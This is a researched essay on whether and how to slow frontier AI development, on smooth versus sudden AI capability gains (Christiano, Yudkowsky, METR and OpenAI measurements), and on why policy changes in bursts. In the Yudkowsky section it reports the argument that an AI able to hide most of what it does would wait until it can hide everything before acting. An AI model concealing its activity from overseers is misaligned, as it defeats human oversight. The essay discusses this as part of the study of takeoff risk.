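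Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China might combine its companies' computing power while American companies kept competing, or the export controls that limit China's access to chips might break down. Parrack's calculation also concerns original research. A rival that copies much of the leader's work can advance faster than its own computing power would allow, so poor security could cancel the American advantage even without a slowdown.

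Lifland accepts that the United States can slow down somewhat by itself but thinks this is not enough. Lifland argues that nobody is likely to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, so the slowdown has to last many years, far longer than any American lead, and would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

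Amodei mentions international coordination only briefly in the second essay, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei expects a domestic slowdown to be enough. The two disagree mostly about how long alignment research will take. The United States can probably slow down for a year without other countries if that is enough time to solve the important problems, but if they will take a decade, even having nine times China's computing power will not give it enough time.

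An international agreement to slow AI may be out of reach. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is fairly pessimistic about domestic rules and more so about international ones. But it warns against ruling out extraordinary efforts, since political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. A slowdown in the United States would still be useful preparation for an agreement, because Chinese negotiators are unlikely to accept limits that American companies have never had to follow, or inspections that nobody has tried.

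### Who should set the pace?

Many people who agree that AI should slow down, including the political communication scholar Dave Karpf, do not want Amodei to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that each proposal sounds reasonable in outline but not on closer examination.

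The embedded evaluators are Karpf's main example. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks obey those supervisors because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines, while an evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation has no such power.

The evaluators' pay is a further problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects evaluators to apply for those jobs if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn. But if Anthropic's backers match staff salaries, the evaluators depend on the company they are checking. The result could resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron before the energy company collapsed.

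The business analyst Ben Thompson (2026) also sees a commercial motive. In *Frontier Overhangs*, he accepts that the wish to slow AI may be sincere, but adds that slower progress at the frontier would help the leading companies strategically.

Amodei answers part of this criticism in his November essay. He now wants the government to require evaluators at every frontier company, and to license outside testers or do the testing itself. Officials could block a model, and people could still sue. This proposal is far from industry self-regulation, which Karpf said in September that Amodei favored. A rule that benefits a company can still be a good one. Anthropic would gain less from a compute cap than from a licensing scheme that kept new companies out.

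Until Congress acts, though, Karpf's complaint still applies. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period it recommends that the law require, and it can end the experiment when it likes. It also now has public shareholders. Parekh reports that the share price was up about 8% in early trading on the news. Shareholders therefore did not seem alarmed by these first steps, but they may react differently to a measure that delays progress by a year.

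### A policy that nobody has defined

One of the first complaints about pacing was that nobody had settled what the word means. Leicht (2026) makes this complaint in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, but thinks the speed of AI progress is a good reason for the interest in pacing. Without an agreed definition, opponents can attack things that supporters do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that pacing would not bring.

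Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Governments could limit the resources used for AI development, such as compute, require companies to meet safety standards before going further, or limit how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence, because each has weaknesses. Limits on resources are easy to measure but seem fairly easy to game, and a company has a strong incentive to describe its capability research as something else.

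Leicht worries more about what politicians will do if nobody prepares a workable method. A frightening incident or a burst of progress might lead them to shut down a company or two, ban new models, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal. Leicht thinks fear of China would no longer stop them.

Even people who want rapid progress have a reason to help design a slowdown. Their worst outcome is a crackdown that ends private control of AI, and Leicht thinks this is most likely if AI advances so fast that politicians panic. A slowdown could also reduce the need for other rules. If hospitals and power companies have time to repair their software before the next model arrives, the government has less reason to regulate the model itself.

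The proposals have become more specific since the open letter. Larsen and Dean's proposal, published on the same day as Leicht's complaint, gives a figure for the cap and lists what companies should record. Many details are still missing, such as who would employ the auditors and what would happen to a company that hid its chips. But a legislature could already draft a waiting period or a disclosure rule.

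### Should one company stop by itself?

Governments may take years to impose any of this, so some people want individual companies to stop without waiting for their rivals. Scott Alexander attacked the idea in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). As Alexander defines it, SURA says that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and that their worried employees must quit. SURA includes no plan for what to do if nobody follows.

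*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument. Alexander most wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, and thinks people should work for it, but he expects it to fail. People would then have to rely on Plan C, in which the most careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Plan C is much less likely to work if those companies have already stopped and their most worried staff have left.

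Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he disputes what Alexander concludes from it. He argues that a resignation or a pause can draw public attention without destroying a company's ability to do safety work, and he expects reasonable versions of the strategy to improve the odds even under Plan C.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it is in practice the same as the nationalist argument for racing. In both, a group believes that it is good and that its rivals are dangerous, and concludes that it should build powerful AI first. Every competitor can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Buterin wants people to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them.

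In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and moves its staff to alignment research and products. The company defines the pause to suit its own projects and teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If the others do not join in, it resumes training.

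Such a pause puts only part of a company's lead at risk. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead and stops for one month. If nobody follows, it resumes with a lead of about two months. If others follow, the industry might slow down for six months. The pause is worth trying when the chance that others follow is above one in seven, provided a month of shared slowdown is worth as much as a month of lead. People who think the lost month of lead could decide whether AI is safe, or who expect the pause to last longer than planned, would want that chance to be higher.

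Alexander might prefer a conditional promise, in which a company agrees to pause if its rivals do, since it then risks none of its lead. Irving replies that companies do not necessarily find this easier to agree to. The company must judge, usually from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals have really paused, and then give up revenue based on that judgment. Companies rarely act on such evidence. If several companies made the same promise, they could all continue developing AI while each waited for proof that the others had paused.

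Verified disclosures would help with both unilateral and conditional pauses. A company that paused first could prove that it had, and its rivals would have less excuse to doubt it. Companies that had promised to pause on some condition would know when that condition had been met, and the company that paused first could see within weeks whether any others had joined it.

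## Does AI capability rise smoothly or in jumps?

A waiting period helps testers only if the next model resembles the ones they already know how to test. Safety margins below a capability threshold and laws written for today's systems also depend on this resemblance. Paul Christiano wrote the standard case for expecting each system to resemble the last, years before he warned of a possible AI takeover within twelve months.

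### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself. If many companies want powerful AI, one of them will probably build the slightly worse version first. That version would transform the economy and give its owners great military power. By the time the incredibly powerful system arrived, the world would already be changing quickly, and its makers would have less of an advantage over everyone else.

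Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, in a passage quoted by a reader in a discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, so if he is right, people will live through a four-year boom before output first doubles in a single year.

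The test measures speed more than smoothness. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple example in which AI can fully replace human labour, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Over four years it grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which, with some ordinary growth, doubles world output. The next year it reaches 300%, and world output doubles within a single year for the first time. Takeoff barely counts as slow in this case, because the four-year doubling finishes just as the one-year doubling begins.

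If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces a third as much as people do. In the four years before that, AI has added only about a third to world output. Takeoff therefore counts as fast, although AI output follows a smooth curve in both cases. The comment's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, in this sense, was between 40% and 50%, up from an earlier 30%. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy doubled within the following year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even if benchmark scores had risen steadily.

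History is of little help with the test. For the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The period after 1300 nearly qualified. Output doubled in the next 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output then fell, so much of the growth after 1300 was a recovery, which is a poor model for what AI might do.

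### Yudkowsky's replies

In 2021 Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage, then debated it with Christiano. Yudkowsky accepted that some weaker version always comes first, but thought this might not matter. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, its builders had a pile that almost could. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just slower aeroplanes.

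He gave two reasons why a small technical difference could have large effects. First, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in how well computers played. Second, the world has thresholds. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. And an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes months.

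Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until AI abruptly ended the world. On that view, Christiano's test gives no warning, because the absence of a four-year doubling could mean either that AI is weak or that it has not yet crossed the threshold that matters.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to learn from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have never built anything like a nuclear plant. Christiano replied that chimpanzees were not selected for usefulness, and that traits often change suddenly when nothing is selecting for them. Companies do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. Adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape had produced an animal that could master a huge range of new subjects, so he thought there must be small design changes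 that bring very wide abilities, and that AI researchers could find one too.

Evidence since then partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Companies have sold a long series of gradually better models, much as Christiano's argument would suggest, and no secret project has overtaken them all. But world output has stayed near its old trend while AI has gone from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous theorems. Yudkowsky expected this, although slow adoption by businesses explains it equally well. As a commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* pointed out, small economic effects count against a slow takeoff with large economic consequences, but they do not show that a sudden jump in capability is coming.

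### How often technologies jump

To find out how common jumps are, AI Impacts examined nearly 40 technological trends, such as building height and travel speed, and published the main results in 2020 in *Discontinuous progress in history*. It measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, had arrived at once. A jump of at least ten years counted as a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years counted as a large discontinuity. Ten events clearly passed the hundred-year mark, and about a third of the trends included at least one such event.

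Some of the ten jumps came from a new physical principle or material. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. A ceramic discovered in 1987 carried current without resistance at 93 degrees above absolute zero, when the record had recently been about 35. Other jumps came when a different technology took over an old job. Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, messages crossed the ocean only as fast as a ship. Others came when people paid for something enormous. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that lost money, was far larger than any earlier ship.

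The *Great Eastern* fits Christiano's argument well, because shipowners wanted profit rather than size, so nobody had built ships of intermediate size. Explosives are a poor fit, because armies had wanted more powerful ones for centuries and their power still jumped. Strong demand for a quality probably makes jumps in it less likely, but the discovery of a new principle can still cause one.

The survey probably makes jumps look more common than they are, because the researchers chose many of the trends after hearing that they might contain one. Its standard for a jump is also very high for AI, where ten years of progress separates toy programs from systems that do professional work. A jump equal to one year of progress would be tiny compared with the telegraph's, but it could take a model past two capability thresholds between consecutive tests.

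### When the scoring creates the jump

Language models also seemed to gain some abilities in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

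A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it has a 50% chance of getting each digit right, it has a 0.1% chance of getting the whole answer right. At 70% per digit that chance rises to 3%, at 90% to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. The model therefore seems to learn arithmetic suddenly when only whole answers count, even if its accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

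More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models by how well they had learned to predict text, not by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then they began to improve. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them.

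Calling jumps in capability a "mirage" can also make people too comfortable. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer has no use for nine correct digits, so the jump is real for them. A forecaster who gives partial credit for each correct digit can see the jump coming, but only if they already know which task to watch.

Average capability can rise smoothly even when performance on individual tasks jumps. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As models improve, they often go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, but this happens at different times for different tasks, so the average rises smoothly.

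The easy stretch that Fithian found in METR's scale, between about 2 and 30 minutes, can also make steady progress look like a slowdown, because models' horizons would grow quickly through it and more slowly afterward. The best models passed that stretch some time ago and their horizons have since grown faster, which makes the recent growth more impressive.

### What makes an intelligence explosion grow or fizzle

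All of this concerns progress driven mostly by people. AI could change the pace by taking over the research, but experts disagree about how much. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe some observers who expect full automation of AI research and possibly rapid acceleration, and others who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

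A simple model shows what they disagree about. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*

The number *r* is the return to research. Each time total effort doubles, the software doubles *r* times. If good ideas become hard to find quickly, *r* is low. Once AI does all the research, the effort that goes in each month is proportional to *A*, because better software does more research on the same chips. Each doubling of *A* then takes

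2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. When *r* is exactly 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work and the AI workforce can do twice as much per month, so the pace stays the same. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Return to research (*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months | 3 months |
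| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 24 months | 14 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months | 22 years |

The loop sustains itself and progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the loop dies out, though AI would still improve as companies bought more chips. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely good software after about 20 months. That is impossible, so *r* must fall as researchers run out of improvements, and an explosion would end at some unknown limit.

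The model also leaves out the need to test ideas, and large experiments need chips. Suppose that, with a fixed supply of chips, useful research grows with the square root of the AI workforce, so doubling the workforce raises research by only 41%. The loop then accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. But better software might reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would loosen this limit. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion concerns how far AI can replace experiments with better ideas, and researchers have little direct evidence because no company has yet handed all its research to AI.

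In 2023, Tom Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to being able to do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. This was the middle of a wide range. If AI became able to do all human jobs this century, he gave about a 10% chance that the change would take less than three months, 25% that it would take less than a year and 80% that it would take less than ten years. He thought the shorter times were possible partly because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy.

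In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden left out the economy and modelled only how software improves after AI takes over AI research. They used starting values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and let the returns fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

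A range from 0.4 to 3.6 covers every row of the table and more, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to prepare for difficulties lasting a year or a generation. Better estimates are hard to get from past data because companies were adding chips, staff, money and ideas at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### What the measurements of 2026 add

METR's time horizons are the longest record of AI doing this kind of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the best models' time horizon at about 110 minutes. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

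Capability data showed no sign of an explosion up to March 2025. When METR fitted a straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbola to the data, the exponential fitted much better than the others. A loop with *r* above 1 would produce a hyperbola, which climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Some researchers had still expected a leap in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had thought horizons might reach eight hours by that August (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

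Forecasters then began to underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back on Cotra's January prediction that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Cotra did not take the figure literally, but concluded that her forecast had been much too cautious. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the same model was only slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

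Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, looks more like a jump. Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two* roughly estimates that the new model scored about 8 points higher than one released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months. That is far short of what AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity, but it would have used up a company's four-month safety margin.

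In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people who saw only public models could reasonably think Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. When METR later added models that Anthropic had not released, the data looked more like a general acceleration. Progress that staff saw as gradual may therefore look sudden to outsiders only because the company did not release the models in between.

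METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This finding draws on the same index, which put progress at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Lifland and colleagues. Both numbers call for caution because researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report. Also, no one can rerun the same year without AI to see how fast the company would have gone.

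In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated something closer to daily work: how often agents finished, without human intervention, the research tasks that staff gave them. The Rundown AI gives the main results.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

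By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with METR's recent doubling time, which would imply almost a fourfold rise. However, the mix of tasks changed over the period, and some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

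The averages also hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding for inference, the process of running finished models. Such gaps limit how fast research can go overall. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only four times as fast. In an earlier report in September, OpenAI likewise said that the tasks AI does worst would become the important bottlenecks. It named computing power as another limit, and found that planning was still a tiny part of what agents did.

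Claims about productivity deserve more doubt than task scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff now contribute eight times as much code per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good as the old, though others at METR disagreed. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an experiment from METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025), programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved much since then, but surveys of researchers who like their tools are still weak evidence of productivity gains.

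AI capability is also getting harder to measure, and the errors could be large enough to make a real jump hard to detect. METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose above 270 hours if evaluators counted certain disputed runs as successes, and METR considered none of its three estimates robust, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

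The evidence from 2026 shows fairly clearly that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about *r*. A company that gives its researchers a powerful new tool will speed up once, even if every later doubling takes longer than the last. Better evidence would be several doublings in a row, each faster than the one before, without a matching increase in chips.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

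This gap in the evidence is largely why two informed people can read the same reports so differently. In their November conversation with Patel, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described an explosion in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, until it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, because the evidence did not justify more. Kokotajlo put it at over 50%.

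Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects automated researchers to soon fix present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need to learn something. Erdil mainly doubts the acceleration, because automated researchers may turn out to need more chips and more data from the real world, in which case progress would slow early.

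AI is improving fastest at work in which a computer can check the answer. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research is work of this kind, because a company can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and let AI researchers raise those scores. A study that Patel helped fund found that better data improved the first stage of training more than better model designs did between 2019 and 2026. Most of the gain came from filtering data and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

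One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replies that choosing a measure that AI cannot cheat on is most of the work. METR's newest tests give her some support. Newsroom America reports that AI models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this kind of judgement is the bottleneck, agents could finish more and more tasks while research as a whole sped up only modestly.

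Erdil should raise his estimate if a company's progress kept accelerating in a year when its supply of research chips barely grew. A compute cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose would test this, though its purpose is to prevent the acceleration. Kokotajlo should lower his estimate if AI had automated nearly all of a company's research and progress was only two or three times as fast as before. If 2027 ended without full automation, he would have reason to push back his dates, but not necessarily to doubt that an explosion would follow automation. He has already revised his dates in response to evidence. In August he saw an even chance that an AI better than the best human research teams would arrive before 2029, and after METR's November report he thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

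Their forecasts for 2027 may provide an earlier test of who is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and direct robots to fold laundry at about human speed. That would be impressive but still leave most jobs to people.

### Smooth scores, sudden effects

Even if Christiano is right that each model is only slightly better than the last, people may still experience jumps, because they use a tool only once it is good enough. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described such a jump at the end of 2025. He wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many much harder coding problems became possible.

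OpenAI's success rates show how such a line can arise. Suppose that a task would take a researcher three hours and that checking an agent's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, the researcher must still do the task. At a success rate of 23%, delegating saves 0.7 hours of work on average but adds an hour of checking, so it isn't worthwhile. At 46%, it saves 1.4 hours for the same hour of checking. Delegating starts to save time overall when the success rate passes one in three. A laboratory whose agents improved by a few percentage points a month could therefore go from delegating none of these tasks to delegating all of them within a few weeks.

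Real laboratories have many kinds of task, each with its own threshold for when AI is worth using, so their use of AI rises more smoothly than it would for a single task. Use can still grow much faster than ability. While the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled, the time that agents spent working for the average OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, although falling costs and new habits may explain part of that increase. A criminal deciding whether to use an AI tool faces the same kind of choice, but usually has less to lose from a failed attempt.

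The success rate at which delegating becomes worthwhile can also change while the model stays the same. If better software cut the checking time from an hour to half an hour, delegating would be worthwhile at a success rate of one in six, and the March agents would already have been good enough. An evaluator who tested only the model would have missed this change.

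## Do governments respond in proportion to a growing problem?

Political scientists who measure policy change have mostly found long periods in which very little happens, interrupted by bursts. AI rules could therefore stay the same for years and then change suddenly, even if AI improves steadily. Matthew Barnett instead expected governments to tighten their rules as AI visibly improved.

### Why policy moves in bursts

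Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the leading explanation, *punctuated equilibrium*, in 1993. They borrowed the term from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. They argue that officials receive far more warnings than they can consider, so officials concentrate on a few urgent issues and do too little about the rest. When a neglected problem finally gets their attention, officials have years of inaction to make up for and may overreact. Jones and Baumgartner call this *disproportionate information processing* in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005).

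Institutions also resist change. A new law may need the agreement of a committee, two legislative chambers and a president, and opponents can often block it at any one of these stages. Jones (2003) argues that this *friction* seldom causes permanent gridlock. Pressure builds until it overcomes the resistance, and then policy changes substantially.

Suppose the spending needed to deal with a problem grows by 4% a year. A government that responds in proportion raises spending by 4% every year. A second government keeps spending flat until the need exceeds it by at least 20%, then closes the whole gap. This means it changes nothing for four years and raises spending by about 22% in the fifth. The two governments spend the same amount every fifth year, but people who depend on the second get less than they need in the other four.

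Attention can also feed on itself, as politicians and journalists take up an issue because others have. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, studied parliamentary questions and media coverage in Belgium in the 1990s and found that friction and this self-reinforcing attention each contributed to the bursts. *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda* analyses nearly a million answers that Americans gave between 1939 and 2015 when asked to name the country's most important problem. It finds that the public's priorities also changed in bursts, so a legislature that followed its voters perfectly would still act unevenly.

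### What budgets show

Budgets are a convenient test because governments record them in numbers every year. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, compared budget changes across many Western democracies and found a similar pattern in presidential and parliamentary systems, and in national and local government. Most changes were tiny, few were moderate, and a surprising number were huge. This pattern was less pronounced in local governments than in national ones, and in most systems it was more pronounced for increases than for cuts.

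*How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke 2019) reanalyzes 204 changes in total US spending, an especially long record. The largest change is roughly 30 times the median one. A bell curve with the same median would practically never produce a change that large.

The usual argument is that proportionate responses should produce a bell curve of budget changes. If officials adjust a budget in response to many separate pieces of news, each in proportion to its importance, most of the news partly cancels out and moderate changes are common. The budget changes of the second government in the example above would instead form a spike at zero and a cluster at 22%, with nothing in between.

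Critics reply that this inference assumes the problems themselves follow a bell curve. A government that multiplies its military spending when a war begins may be responding in proportion. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) shows that the usual assumptions also require the spread of incoming problems to stay constant over time, and gives an example from a major opinion survey in which the spread changed. Stock market returns also have fat tails, even though traders can respond within seconds, so fat tails alone do not prove that institutions are slow.

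Comparing stages of the same political process gives better evidence. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) found that in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, changes were more concentrated in bursts at later stages of policymaking, where action requires more agreement. Early and late stages deal with the same problems, so unevenness in the problems cannot easily explain the difference.

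Fatke makes a narrower objection to the work of Jones and colleagues, who had described the pattern as a *power law*, a specific mathematical curve. Fatke found that other fat-tailed curves fit the American data equally well. This weakens the claim to have found a general law of budgets, but all the curves that fit well allow for large, sudden budget changes.

Some budgets grow steadily. *How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) looked at 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2014 and found that almost 65% of changes belonged to runs of at least four years in the same direction. Medicare, which provides health insurance mainly for older Americans, rose from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, or about 7% a year. Housing assistance jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. But the long runs also contained bursts, and about a fifth of the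 growing runs produced 80% of all the increases.

Medicare grew steadily largely because the law entitles people to treatment, so spending rises with the number of patients and the cost of their care without a yearly vote. Changing an AI safety rule usually requires a new decision. Such a rule may also be harder to adjust by small amounts than a budget, since a country either has a licensing law or does not. AI rules are therefore likely to change in bursts at least as much as spending does, unless someone designs them to adjust automatically.

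### Crises and policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of when such bursts happen. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely independently. A new law becomes likely during a *policy window*, when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable mood come together. An election can open a window, and so can a *focusing event*, such as a disaster that makes a problem hard to ignore. Windows tend to close quickly, because attention moves to another issue or people believe they have dealt with the first one.

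Legislators have little time to invent a policy while a window is open, so they tend to use one that already exists. Kingdon called the earlier work of refining a proposal and getting people used to it "softening up". Segal and Baumgartner point to American drug regulation as an example. Congress strengthened it in 1938 and 1962, after medical disasters, but officials had been slowly rethinking it in the years between.

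For AI, the content of a law may therefore depend on which incident happens first. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals, a legislature may pass strict rules on hacking and none on biological weapons, even if the model is dangerous in both ways. Harms that build up without a dramatic event may never give legislators an opportunity to act. A crisis could still produce a proportionate rule if someone had already drafted one. Otherwise, legislators are more likely to write one strict rule for the systems that caused the alarm, and that rule will start to go out of date as soon as the opportunity to legislate passes.

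### Why emergency powers may not recede

Rules that follow capability must also be able to loosen. A feared ability may turn out to be harmless, or hospitals may repair the weaknesses that made a model dangerous. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave a reason to doubt that governments will loosen their rules. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that American government expanded in wars and depressions and then shrank afterwards, but not all the way. In 1943, for example, the United States began collecting income tax directly from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and it still does. Officials and others who benefit from a new power defend it, and the public gets used to it.

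This *ratchet effect* adds up. If each crisis brings ten new powers and the government later gives up six of them, it will have 20 more powers after five crises. Expecting a ratchet can also prevent useful rules, because a company that would accept a strict rule for one year will fight it if it expects the rule to last twenty.

The pandemic is a partial counterexample. The United Kingdom lifted its final Covid restrictions in May 2022, according to Hallett's *Module 2 Report*. But those restrictions burdened nearly everyone every day, so ministers faced constant pressure to end them. Few voters would notice an outdated rule about AI training, although the companies it restricted would lobby hard against it.

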